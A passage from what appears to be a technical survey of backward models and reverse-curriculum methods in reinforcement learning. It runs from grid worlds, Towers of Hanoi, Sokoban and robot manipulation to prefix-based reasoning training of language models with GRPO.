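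Two systems from 2018 train neural networks to predict the steps that came before a goal or a reward. In *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning*, the designer supplies the goal and the agent predicts the steps leading up to it. *Recall Traces* (Goyal, Brakel and colleagues, 2018) doesn't assume a known goal, and its agent works back from the most valuable states it has found so far. Neither system needs anyone to place the agent near the goal.

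Both descend from prioritized sweeping, which Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published in 1993. In the corridor, an ordinary agent took three attempts to fill in the values for "down" because each update carried value back only one step. Prioritized sweeping records which steps have led into each state. When a state's value changes, it updates those steps next, starting with the ones whose values are likely to change most. An agent that has walked once from the top cell to the lower exit can then fill in 1, 0.9 and 0.81 straight away.

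Prioritized sweeping relies on a record of the agent's steps, so it can't work backward through places the agent has never been. For example, an agent that hasn't found the exit has no recorded step into it. A neural network can guess at such steps.

### Imagining steps back from a known goal

The backward model in *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* takes a state s′ and an action a and predicts how much that action changed the state:

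b(s′,a) = s′ − s

Subtracting the predicted change from s′ gives the previous state, s. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and the goal is in the top right corner. Near the start, it learns that moving right adds 1 to its horizontal position. It can apply the same rule at the goal, which it has never seen, and conclude that it could have arrived from one cell to the left. A network that predicted positions directly would have no training examples from that corner.

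The agent learns from a replay memory, a store of transitions that it samples repeatedly during training. The system adds imagined transitions to this memory in a loop:

1. The agent takes a real step and stores it.
2. It draws a batch of stored transitions and uses them to train its values and the backward model.
3. It picks a state from the set of known goals.
4. It chooses an action, either at random or by its estimated value, and the backward model predicts the state before that action.
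5. It looks up the reward, stores the imagined transition, and repeats steps 4 and 5 from the predicted state.

Value therefore starts to spread outward from the goal while the agent is still exploring near the start, and the two regions eventually meet.

The method assumes that some goal states are known and that the agent can query the reward function at any time. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy for a grid. For a tidy kitchen, the designer would have to supply complete goal states, including the position of every cup, and a reward function that works on kitchens the model generates. Success examples could provide the goal states, but not the reward function.

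### The Towers of Hanoi in reverse

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pillars and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves one disc at a time and may not put a larger disc on a smaller one. In the two-disc version, both discs start on pillar 1 and the goal is to move them to pillar 3. The agent can try to move either disc to any pillar, so it has six actions. It receives a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle and loses 0.01 for every other step, and γ is 0.99.

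The last move before the solved state must have been "move the small disc to pillar 3", because the large disc can't slide in underneath. But the small disc could have come from pillar 1 or pillar 2, so undoing this action has two possible results, although taking it always has one. The table follows the branch in which the small disc was on pillar 2.

| Action to undo | Possible positions before it | Value of the action |
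|---|---|---|
| Small disc to pillar 3 | Small disc on 1 or 2, large disc on 3 | 1 |
| Large disc to pillar 3 | Small disc on 2, large disc on 1 | −0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.98 |
| Small disc to pillar 2 | Small disc on 1 or 3, large disc on 1 | −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9602 |

One position in the last row has both discs on pillar 1, which is where the puzzle starts. The agent has solved the puzzle in three imagined steps, without needing to receive the reward.

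If a network can give only one answer and its training data contain both predecessors equally often, it minimises its error by predicting an impossible state in between, with half a disc on pillar 1 and half on pillar 2. The same problem arises when an agent is next to a wall, because it may have just stepped there or may have bumped into the wall and stayed put. For this puzzle, *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses a model that predicts probabilities. The program describes each disc with three bits, one for each pillar, and the model gives the probability that each bit changed by −1, 0 or 1.

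This can still produce impossible positions. If the program draws each bit separately and the two predecessors are equally likely, a quarter of the draws put the small disc on pillars 1 and 2 at once, and another quarter put it on no pillar. Random actions cause a similar problem. Undoing "move left" in the grid's right-hand corner puts the agent outside the grid, and in the solved puzzle five of the six actions couldn't have been the last move.

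The researchers compared their system with deep double Q-learning, a standard method that learns only from real steps. They ran both 10 times on each task.

| Task | Fewest steps to the goal | Imagined steps in a row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of side 5 | 8 | 10 | No loss from imagining steps |
| Grids of side 10, 15 and 20 | 18, 28 and 38 | 10 | An advantage that grew with the grid |
| Hanoi, two discs | 3 | 5 | Similar or better |
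| Hanoi, three discs | 7 | 5 | Better than the standard method, but performance degraded |

The researchers suspect that the backward model overfitted with three discs, meaning it learned its training data too closely to predict well on other data. Impossible positions may also have contributed, because a third disc adds three more bits that can conflict.

The comparison wasn't quite even because the two methods used different learning rates. In the grids, the new system's rate was five times the standard method's, which could explain some of its speed. For the puzzle, the researchers lowered the new system's rate to a fifth of the standard method's because this gave better results. Both tasks are also tiny (the three-disc puzzle has only 27 positions), so they are good illustrations but weak evidence about robots.

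### Working back from states the agent has found

Goyal and colleagues' model predicts the action as well as the previous state:

q(Δs, a | s′) = q(a | s′) × q(Δs | a, s′)

One network predicts which action led to s′, and another predicts the change Δs = s − s′, which the program adds to s′ to recover the previous state s. In the solved puzzle, the first network can learn that the last action was almost certainly "move the small disc to pillar 3", so the program doesn't have to undo actions at random. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) likewise trains a separate backward policy to choose the actions. It also uses a forward model, so that neither model has to generate all the imagined data.

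Goyal and colleagues call each imagined trajectory a recall trace. The agent keeps its best trajectories in memory, trains the backward model on them, and picks a state with a high estimated value or a high reward. The model then generates several traces ending there. The agent imitates them by adjusting its policy π to increase this sum over all the steps in a trace:

Σ log π(a|s)

If a trace moves down from the corridor's middle cell and the policy moves down from that cell half the time, that step contributes −0.69. Increasing the probability to 90% raises the contribution to −0.11. Between rounds of imitation, the agent continues ordinary reinforcement learning.

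| | *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* | Goyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where backward steps start | Goals that the designer supplies | High-value states found so far, or goals from another program |
| What the model predicts | The previous state, for a chosen action | The action and the previous state |
| How the agent uses the steps | To update its values | To imitate the actions |
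| Reward needed for imagined states | Yes | No |

This method can't find the first reward. Until the corridor agent has entered the lower exit, every cell has the same value, so the agent has no reason to work back from any particular cell. If it picks one anyway, it will learn new ways to reach a place that may be worthless. Ordinary exploration has to find the exit first, which is hard when reward is sparse. After that, the agent can use traces to learn other routes to the exit instead of finding each one by chance. Goyal and colleagues note that if the designer knows the goal, the traces can start there.

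In their first experiment, the agent had to find a goal in a grid divided into four rooms. It used a correct backward model instead of a learned one. The benefit of traces grew with the size of the grid. At side 19, several runs of the standard method never learned the task in the time allowed, but every run with traces learned it. Prioritized experience replay, which repeats selected real transitions, was competitive at side 11, but traces did better at side 15 and led the agent to visit more of the grid.

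The next test used a learned model and a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach as much of a U-shaped maze as possible. The traces started from goals that another program generated to suit the robot's current ability. The robot took 155 training steps to become able to reach 63% of the maze with traces, compared with 275 without them.

Traces also sped up two standard learning methods on simulated walking tasks. Adding a forward model to one of those methods hadn't helped. However, these tasks reward the robot for moving forward quickly, so the first reward is easy to find. The researchers ran only two trials per task for one of the standard methods, compared with five for their own, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

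The traces had to be short because each prediction feeds into the next, so errors build up. For the walking robots, the researchers set the length by hand at 10 to 50 steps. When they trained the agent more often on traces, they had to shorten them further. In 12-by-12 and 14-by-14 grids, an agent trained heavily on long traces sometimes reached the maximum reward, after which its performance collapsed.

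### Removing detours

An accurate trace can also be a poor one to imitate. A backward model that undoes random moves in a maze will produce a trajectory that wanders in circles before it reaches the goal.

Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling (2023), in *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies*, remove these detours before the agent imitates anything. Their agent first explores a maze at random, without reward, and trains a backward model on what it sees. The model generates many steps backward from a given goal. The program joins these steps into a map and calculates each state's shortest distance to the goal. It keeps a step for imitation only if the step reduces that distance.

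The maze measured 20 by 20 squares, with 234 positions the agent could occupy. The agent saw it as an image from above. An attempt counted as successful if the agent reached the goal within 1.5 times the shortest distance. With a single goal in one corner, the agent succeeded from 88% to 93% of the positions, depending on the corner. With a goal in every corner, it succeeded from 95% of them and nearly always went to the closest goal.

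So a known goal and a backward model can be enough to train a policy without a reward function. But the random exploration had to cover the maze well enough to train the model, which would be much harder in a large environment. *Looking Backward* (2024) similarly points out that the method depends heavily on the quality of the backward model and was tested only in fairly simple mazes.

### What happens when a prediction is wrong

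A forward model can also generate imagined steps, and it has the advantage that each action in a deterministic world leads to only one state. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) explain why a backward model may nonetheless be safer while still inaccurate. A forward model starts from a real state and predicts what follows, so if the prediction is wrong, the agent changes the value of a real state based on something that won't happen. A backward model starts from a real state and predicts what came before, so a mistake may only change the value of a state that doesn't exist.

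In the Towers of Hanoi, for instance, the agent may give a high value to a position in which the small disc is on two pillars. It will never be in that position, so it will never act on the value. (In a neural network the error can still spread, because changing the value of one state also changes the values of similar ones.)

But some wrong predictions involve real states. Suppose the small disc is on pillar 2 and the large one is on pillar 3, and the backward model undoes "move the large disc to pillar 3". If the model hasn't learned the rules, it may predict that both discs were on pillar 2 and that the large one slid out from underneath. That position exists, and the agent now values that illegal move at 0.98. It values the best legal move there at only 0.9602, so it will try the illegal one whenever it reaches that position, until real experience corrects the value.

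van Hasselt and colleagues compared the two kinds of model in a four-room grid. The agent learned faster with the backward model, both when its moves always worked and when 20% of steps took it to a random neighbouring cell. When its moves always worked, though, the forward model caught up, and late in training the backward model did slightly worse than simply replaying real steps. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats their reasoning, and adds that an accurate backward model performs about as well as a good forward one.

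The researchers suspect that the backward model fell behind because its correct answers change as the agent learns. Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, give the formula:

P(s,a | s′) = d(s) × π(a|s) × P(s′|s,a) / d(s′)

The environment determines only P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The other terms depend on the agent, since π(a|s) is its policy and d(s) is how often it visits s.

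Suppose an agent has solved the two-disc puzzle ten times, and in nine of them the small disc made its last move from pillar 1. A backward model trained on these attempts gives pillar 1 a probability of 90%. In the shortest solution, however, the small disc makes its last move from pillar 2, and coming from pillar 1 takes an extra move. The model has learned the agent's habit, and will mostly generate the longer route until enough new attempts outweigh the old ones. A forward model doesn't have this problem because moving a disc has the same result no matter who moves it or how often.

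Chelu and colleagues also tested which environments suit each kind of model. They built some networks that narrowed, with 500 states leading into 50 and those into 5, and others that widened, with the numbers reversed. Backward steps worked better in the narrowing networks, where each new discovery about a late state applies to many earlier ones. Forward steps worked better in the widening networks. A task with one goal and many ways of reaching it resembles a narrowing network, at least near the end. These tests measured how well the agent predicted values, and the agent didn't have to choose actions.

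### Values from states that cannot occur

When the agent imagines several backward steps in a row, even a mistake that looks harmless can spread. After the first step back from the goal, the agent updates the value of the imagined state using the goal's reward. After the second, it updates the value of a new imagined state using the value of the first. If the first state can't occur, its value may be little more than an arbitrary output of the network, because the agent never visits the state to correct it. The agent has then used that unreliable value to update the second state, which may well be real.

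Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these hallucinated values. Their remedy is to skip the values in between and update every imagined state directly from the real state where the backward steps began. For the start of the two-disc puzzle, this gives:

−0.01 + 0.99 × (−0.01) + 0.99² × 1 = 0.9602

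The answer is the same as in the earlier table, but the calculation uses only the rewards along the way and the reward at the end, so it stays correct even if the network's value for a position in between is very wrong. It doesn't help if the imagined route is impossible.

The researchers compared this with three alternatives: backward steps that update one step at a time, and forward steps with either kind of update. In an environment designed to produce hallucinated values, all three alternatives failed when the model was imperfect, but the new method didn't. They found the same pattern in three standard test environments. They trained the backward model on data from a fixed policy so that its correct answers wouldn't change, but a learning agent wouldn't normally have such data.

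### Sokoban: when the end is unlike the beginning

In the methods described so far, the agent uses backward steps as examples of what to do. Shoham and Elidan (2021), in *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this approach assumes that the right behaviour near the goal is also right near the start. It often isn't in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Close to a solution, the player should push the remaining boxes toward the targets. At the start, some boxes may already be on targets and block the way, so the player first has to push them off.

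Sokoban also has irreversible actions. The player can push a box but can't pull one, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Working backward from the solution turns every push into a pull. Every position the backward agent reaches is solvable, because reversing its moves leads back to the solution. The backward agent therefore never encounters a dead end, and an agent that learned only from its trajectories would have no examples of what to avoid.

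Shoham and Elidan didn't need to learn a backward model, since the rules determine every reverse move. They trained a backward agent to start from the solved level and pull the boxes off the targets. Returning every box to its starting square would have been as hard as solving the level, so they rewarded the agent for moving all the boxes off the targets to anywhere on the board. Another agent then played forward from the start, with information about the backward agent's trajectory added to the description of each state. The researchers call these additions hint features:

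- **Overlap** compares the present position with every position on the backward trajectory and gives the largest number of boxes that are on the same squares.
- **Packing order** counts the boxes on targets, but only if they got there in the right order. The right order is the reverse of the one in which the backward agent removed them.

The forward agent learns a weight for each feature through ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't have to copy the backward agent. If closeness to the backward trajectory doesn't help, the weight for that feature will stay small. The hints can be useful even when the backward agent fails to finish its task.

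The researchers trained both agents on 155 beginners' levels and tested them on 90 harder ones. For each new level, the backward agent searched first, and the forward agent then had about five minutes on one processor core. The table shows how many levels it solved with different features. "Connectivity" is the number of separate areas into which the boxes divide the board. All versions also had basic features such as the number of boxes on targets.

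| Features added to the basic ones | Levels solved, out of 90 |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Connectivity | 60 |
| Overlap | 82 |
| Overlap and connectivity | 86 |
| Overlap and packing order | 86 |
| Overlap, packing order and connectivity | 88 |

Overlap alone accounts for most of the gain, and it uses no knowledge of how to play well. Three hand-built solvers solved 81, 84 and 86 of the same 90 levels, and a fourth, FESS, solved them all.

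Shoham and Elidan's claim that copying the backward agent can hurt has less direct support, because they didn't test an agent that copied it. They instead gave an agent without hints extra practice from nearly solved positions, which helped only slightly. The learned weights fit their explanation better. The forward agent at first gave a positive weight to having boxes on targets, but the weight became negative during training because putting a box on a target too early often blocks the others. Training on only the last few moves of each level would probably not have produced this change.

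The hints also required a person to choose an easier task for the backward agent and decide how to compare its trajectory with the forward agent's position. The comparison was simple in Sokoban, where one can count boxes on squares, but it would be less obvious for the cloth on the table, which can lie in many shapes.

### Reversing steps that really happened

A backward model can represent irreversible actions. For example, it can learn that a broken egg was whole a moment earlier, even though no robot can restore the egg. Problems arise when a method treats a backward step as something the agent could do.

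Jiang, Weng and colleagues (2025) deliberately take that risk in *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a robot on two opposite tasks at once, such as opening and closing a door. They reverse each real transition from s to s′ in one task to get a possible transition from s′ to s in the other. The robot has been in both states, so neither is imagined, but it still has to find an action that takes it from s′ back to s.

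A network called an inverse model proposes the action. It takes two states and predicts which action leads from one to the other:

ā = h(s′,s)

A forward model, g, then predicts where that action would take the robot from s′. If the predicted state g(s′,ā) differs from s by less than 0.01, the method stores the reversed transition as training data for the opposite task. Otherwise, it discards the transition.

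The tests with doors show why this check matters. When a door opens away from the robot, the robot has to hold the handle both to open the door and to close it, so it can reverse most of its movements. When the door opens toward the robot, it can close the door with a push but can't open it by moving its open hand backward. Adding all the reversed transitions from this second kind of door made learning worse. With the check, the robot learned better than it did with no reversed data.

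For such doors, the method can still reuse part of each trajectory, because the door passes through the same angles in the opposite order even if the robot's movements are irreversible. Jiang and colleagues take a successful trajectory of n steps and give the door's position at step t the score Φ = (n − t)/n. A trajectory that closes the door assigns 1 to the open door, 0.5 to its position halfway through and 0 to the closed door. A network learns these scores, and the robot that is learning to open the door receives the change in score as a bonus. This is Ng, Harada and Russell's safe form of reward shaping, but the estimate of which states are close to success comes from the opposite task instead of a designer.

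The researchers tested the complete method on 10 tasks in the robot simulator Robosuite and 12 pairs of tasks in Meta-World. The table shows success rates after different amounts of practice, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results.

| Tasks and method | 50,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robosuite, standard method | 11% | 62% | 93% | 97% |
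| Robosuite, with reversal | 33% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta-World, standard method | 33% | 55% | 66% | Not given |
| Meta-World, with reversal | 38% | 65% | 76% | Not given |

In Robosuite, reversal mainly speeds up learning, since the standard method nearly catches up by the end. The rewards were sparse, and each agent started with ten expert demonstrations in its memory to help it explore. Reversal can get more use out of a success, but like Goyal and colleagues' traces, it needs a success to start from. It also needs a suitable opposite task, and the researchers chose the task pairs themselves.

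### Backward predictions as training exercises

*EnvRL* (2026) also uses predictions about the past to help agents built on language models represent their surroundings, without starting from a goal. During training, the agent sees two consecutive states and has to identify the action that led from one to the other. The loss is −log p(a | s, s′), so this trains an inverse model like the one Jiang and colleagues use. It can't replace a backward model, because it needs the earlier state as input. This training should help the agent distinguish the changes it caused from everything else on the screen. The agent also practises predicting the next state.

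*Σ-LeWM* (2026) adds a true backward model to a system for controlling robots. The system compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the present one and the robot's action. During training, it also learns to predict the previous list from the next one and the action, and to work out the action from the two lists. These extra tasks discourage it from discarding information about how one state led to another. After training, the robot uses only the forward predictions, so the backward model adds no computation when the robot is running.

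## Starting practice next to the goal and moving back

With a backward model, an agent imagines how it could have reached the goal. If someone can place the agent anywhere, it can actually take those last steps. It starts one step from success, and each time it learns to succeed reliably, the start moves further away. Researchers call this a reverse curriculum. The agent acts forward in time on every attempt, so it never learns from an impossible transition.

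### The arithmetic of a ten-step task

Suppose a task takes ten steps. At each step the agent has four possible actions, only one of which is right, and it receives reward only if all ten choices are right. An agent that picks at random would need 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts on average to succeed for the first time.

If the agent starts just before the last step, it has one choice to make and needs 4 attempts on average. When the start moves back a step, the agent again has only one new choice to make, because it already knows what to do afterwards. Ten stages therefore take 40 attempts on average.

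Both figures assume that only one sequence works, that the agent gets no clues before reaching the goal, and that it may repeat actions that have already failed. The figure of 40 also assumes that somebody can put the agent at each of the ten positions, and that the agent remembers each correct action perfectly after one success. If it performs each learned step correctly only 90% of the time, the total rises to about 67.

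Attempts get longer as the start moves back. If a wrong action ends the attempt, the 40 attempts take an average of 85 actions in total, compared with about 1.4 million for the blind search.

### Growing outward from one finished state

Someone still has to know where the ten positions are. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for generating them from a single state in which the task is done.

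One example is a robot arm that has to slide a ring onto a peg. If the designer rewards the arm for bringing the ring close to the bottom of the peg, it learns to hold the ring beside the peg, because lifting it over the top would first take it further from the goal. A sparse reward, given only when the arm completes the task, avoids this, but the arm almost never receives it.

The method runs in a simulator and keeps a list of starts, which at first contains only the finished state. It then repeats four steps:

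1. The program resets the robot to a random start from the list, has it take 50 random actions, and records every state on the way. It does this until it has 10,000 states, then picks 200 of them at random.
2. It adds 100 starts from earlier rounds so that the robot doesn't forget what it has learned.
3. It trains the policy from these 300 starts, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.
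4. It keeps the starts from which the robot succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

The robot has little left to learn from a start where it always succeeds, and it gets no reward from one where it never does. New starts of intermediate difficulty are likely to be near the current ones. The program looks for them by having the robot take random actions, because any state the robot reaches by moving must be possible. Changing the robot's position at random often produces impossible states. For example, a small turn of one joint can put the gripper inside the peg.

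Florensa and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and compared it with ordinary training, which used the same learning algorithm but always started from random places.

| Task | Counts as done when | Starts used for testing | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a point through a G-shaped maze | Within 30 cm of the goal | Anywhere in the maze | Results varied widely between runs |
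| Walk a four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze | Within 50 cm of the goal | Anywhere in the maze | Learned considerably more slowly |
| Put a ring on a 15 cm peg | Within 3 cm of the bottom | Up to 40 cm away | About 10% success |
| Insert and turn a key | Within 3 cm of its final position | Up to 40 cm away | About 2% success |

The reverse curriculum did better on all four tasks. Florensa and colleagues plot its success rates but don't give final percentages. They report that it solved both arm tasks from a wide range of distant starts, while ordinary training barely solved either. In 14% of the test starts for the ring task, the ring was already on the peg, so an arm that could only push it down could still succeed 10% of the time. The maze results varied because some policies learned to approach the goal from only one side. Early in training, the few successful attempts might all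 come from the same direction, and the policy then moved that way wherever it started.

Selecting starts by difficulty also helped. When the researchers kept all the starts, the robot learned more slowly, though it still did better than with ordinary training. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened performance on the key task, where the arm has to insert the key, turn it, push it further and turn it back.

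For this method to work, the program must be able to reset the robot to any state, somebody must supply one state in which the task is finished, and random actions must be able to lead from that state to the usual starting states and back. The last requirement excludes tasks with irreversible steps, such as breaking an egg, because random actions can't undo them.

Even in a reversible task, random movement may miss the states that matter. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) makes this criticism and takes its starting states from demonstrations instead. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) found that a biased set of starting states can make the policy overfit or slow the expansion away from the goal. They therefore trained several agents in parallel and periodically exchanged the networks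 that estimate value.

### Montezuma's Revenge from one demonstration

A demonstration provides a ready-made series of starting points, all known to lead to success. OpenAI used one in 2018 to train an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random play earns a reward only about once every half a million steps.

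The demonstrator recorded 15 minutes of play with a tool that allowed rewinding to correct mistakes, and scored 71,500. Training began near the end of the recording, with 1,024 copies of the agent playing in parallel. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the rest of the game, the starting point moved slightly earlier in the recording. The agent maximised the game's own score and did not have to imitate the demonstrator's actions.

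The finished agent scored 74,500 when it played from the beginning of the game. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. The best earlier score they list is 41,098, from a program that learned by watching YouTube videos.

Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames of play. Because this required so much computation, the researchers couldn't repeat the experiment often enough to measure its reliability. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), adds that some runs never converged.

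The researchers also tested the method on a toy cliff walk, where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other makes it fall. Training time grew exponentially with the cliff's length under ordinary training, but with the square of the length under the reverse curriculum. OpenAI's announcement describes the latter growth as linear. The ten-step example fits the linear description if one counts attempts and the quadratic one if one counts actions. Doubling the task to twenty steps doubles the attempts from 40 to 80, but raises the actions from 85 to 270.

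On two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, the method worked much less well, and Salimans and Chen found no settings that carried the agent through the full curriculum. They suggest two causes:

- The agent rarely reaches exactly the same states as the demonstrator, so it has to recognise similar ones. This may be harder in Gravitar and Pitfall, which the researchers themselves found difficult to play from the reduced images that the agent received.
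- The agent needs some randomness to discover better actions, but too much ruins a long attempt. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row in 35% of attempts, but a hundred in only about 1 in 38,000.

The Montezuma agent was also fragile. When the researchers made it repeat its previous action on a random quarter of frames, its average score fell to 10,000. Human players' scores also drop under such disturbances, but by less. The agent had practised only from states along one route. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) addresses this narrow practice in robotics with a second stage, which gradually adds other starting positions once the robot can complete the task from the beginning of its demonstrations.

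Resnick and colleagues published a method called Backplay in the same year as OpenAI's agent. It also moves the start back along a demonstration, but on a schedule set in advance for each task. The method gave promising results in single-player and multiplayer games. Salimans and Chen tried fixed schedules too, but found that Montezuma's Revenge required a start that moved according to the agent's progress. In 2016, Hosu and Rebedea had restarted Atari agents from demonstration states without moving the start back.

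### Language models that finish a partial solution

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its state is the problem plus everything written so far, so a programmer can easily start it partway through by supplying the first part of a correct solution, called a prefix. The model continues from there, and a long prefix puts it close to the goal. The reward usually comes from a program that checks the final answer.

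Xi, Chen and colleagues introduced this idea under the name R3 in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They cut each worked solution at about five or six points and trained Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, to complete it from each point. The table shows the model's average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

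| Training | Eight tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 60.2 | 41.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.5 | 44.7 |
| Start moves strictly backward | 62.8 | 47.7 |
| R3: all starts mixed together | 65.6 | 50.5 |

Moving strictly backward accounts for only 1.3 of the 4.1 points that R3 gained over ordinary training. Accuracy dropped when the start moved, possibly because the model had overfitted to the short completions it had practised. Mixing the starts prevented this. For this model, having some easier starts seems to have mattered more than their order. Xi and colleagues also found that removing the longest completions from training did more harm than removing the shortest.

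*IRIS* (Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with imitation. The model first imitates worked solutions, moving from easy problems to hard ones, and then practises finishing partial ones. If a solution has n steps, stage k supplies the first n − k − 2. For a six-step solution, stage 0 supplies four steps and stage 4 supplies none. At first, stage 4 has only 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, times the weight of stage 0. After the first tenth of training, all stages have equal weight.

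IRIS gives 2 points for a correct answer and smaller bonuses for numbering the steps properly and ending with a whole number. At stage 0, the model can also earn up to 2.5 points for text that resembles the reference solution, so a wrong answer can earn as much as a correct one if it is close enough to the reference. This bonus shrinks to zero by the last stage.

On mathematics problems in Marathi, with a fifth of the training data in English, IRIS scored 64.2%, compared with 56.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same mixture. The two methods also used different reward functions, so the reverse curriculum may not account for the whole gain. In English, the model scored 86.3% after imitation on all three difficulty levels, and adding the reverse curriculum lowered this to 85.3%. A version without the staged curriculum scored 86.5%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a single pass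 through the data was too little training for the hardest level.

### How much of the solution to give

Many recent methods, including IRIS, use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each receives a reward r of 1 or 0. The size of the update for each solution depends on its advantage:

A = r − the group's average reward

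If one solution out of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 and the others each get −0.125. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, more than 99% of its groups of eight contain no correct solution.

The model learns by comparing correct solutions with incorrect ones, so a group of attempts is most informative when about half succeed. Four successes out of eight provide 16 such pairs, one success provides 7, and none provides 0. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) therefore adjusts the length of the prefixes throughout training to keep the success rate near 50%. Suppose shortening them from 55% to 50% of the solution lowers the success rate from 64% to 58%. At that rate, success would reach 50% with prefixes of about 43%. The program limits each change to 5 percentage points, so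 it tries 45%. Harder problems get slightly longer prefixes than easier ones, and the prefixes shrink to nothing in roughly the last fifth of training.

With the same training computation, a model with 0.6 billion parameters solved 2.1 times as many unseen problems when trained with this method as with ordinary GRPO, and a model with 1.7 billion solved 1.6 times as many. The computation totals exclude the preliminary tests that set the initial prefixes. Completing a prefixed solution requires generating less text, so the model went through its problems about twice in the time ordinary GRPO took to go through them once.

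Two other studies from 2026 found that the start doesn't have to move back gradually. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a few fixed prefixes for each problem, along with the problem on its own. Even a model trained only on prefixed problems got much better at solving those problems from the beginning. This couldn't happen in the ten-step example with a separate table entry for each state. There, practice from step five wouldn't change what the agent does at step one, whereas in a neural network it can.

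*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses one prefix per problem, the shortest that leads the model to at least one correct answer. Half the training problems include the prefix. The researchers think the benefit carries over to problems without one because models often go back over earlier steps while reasoning, and a model that reconsiders the prefix also practises in states closer to the bare problem. To test this, they told the model not to restate or refer back to the prefix. It then did better on problems with prefixes and worse on those without, as the explanation predicts.

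Qu and colleagues chose problems that their model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Rewarding more varied output did little to help the model solve them, and mixing in easier problems stalled progress because training favoured the ones the model could already solve. A model trained with POPE solved about 13% more of the hard problems within eight attempts than one trained on such a mixture.

The table compares the main results. All the models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results show the effect of the training methods but not what the largest current systems can do.

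| Method | Source of the partial solutions | Starting points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | Worked solutions | About five or six per solution, mixed | 65.6, against 61.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning |
| IRIS | Steps that a model wrote from verified answers | After almost every step | 64.2% in Marathi, against 56.7% for GRPO with a different reward |
| Setlur and colleagues | The model's own rare successes | A few fixed points, and the bare problem | Three times the final training reward of imitation followed by reinforcement learning |
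| POPE | Human and other reference solutions | One fixed point, and the bare problem | Up to 58% on competition problems, against 48% before training |
| Beliaev | Reference solutions from another model | Adjusted during training | 1.6 to 2.1 times the accuracy of GRPO |

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (October 2026), whose "rationales" are worked solutions, reports the most extreme contrast. In its simulation, each hard problem contained four difficult decisions. Ordinary GRPO solved 99.1% of the easy problems and 0.0% of the hard ones, while a method that gave adaptive hints solved 99.5% of the hard ones. The hinting method used an average of only 7.4 successful hinted answers per run. The same few decisions recurred across problems, so learning one helped with many problems, which may be less true of real mathematics. Showing the model the whole solution also risks letting it copy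 the final answer.

### Reconstructing the plan

In most of these methods, the model receives the beginning of a solution and practises the end. Simon, Eble and Radons (2026), in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back*, an October preprint, propose using the whole solution to recover the idea behind it. A single model learns three tasks:

- Given a problem and its solution, it reconstructs a plan that could have led there.
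- Given only the problem, it predicts such a plan.
- Given the problem and a plan, it writes a solution.

The plans come in several levels of detail. For a proof that 1 + 2 + … + m equals m(m + 1)/2, the coarsest plan might be "use induction", and a finer one might describe what to check for m = 1 and how to get from m to m + 1. The model reconstructs plans from fine to coarse, but on a new problem it predicts the coarse plan first and then fills in the details.

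This could help where prefixes work badly. In Setlur and colleagues' examples, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included the key idea and then rose sharply, so no prefix made the problem moderately difficult. A plan could provide the key idea directly, and the model would also practise coming up with that idea itself.

The danger is that someone who has read the solution may write a plan that nobody could have thought of from the problem alone. Where a program can check answers, Simon and colleagues suggest generating several plans, having the model attempt the problem with each plan but without the solution, and keeping the plan that works best. On its own, this test would also favour plans that give the solution away, so they instruct the model not to write such plans. They have written software that applies the method to formal mathematical proofs but haven't yet tested whether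 it helps.

### When the agent can't restart or nobody has succeeded

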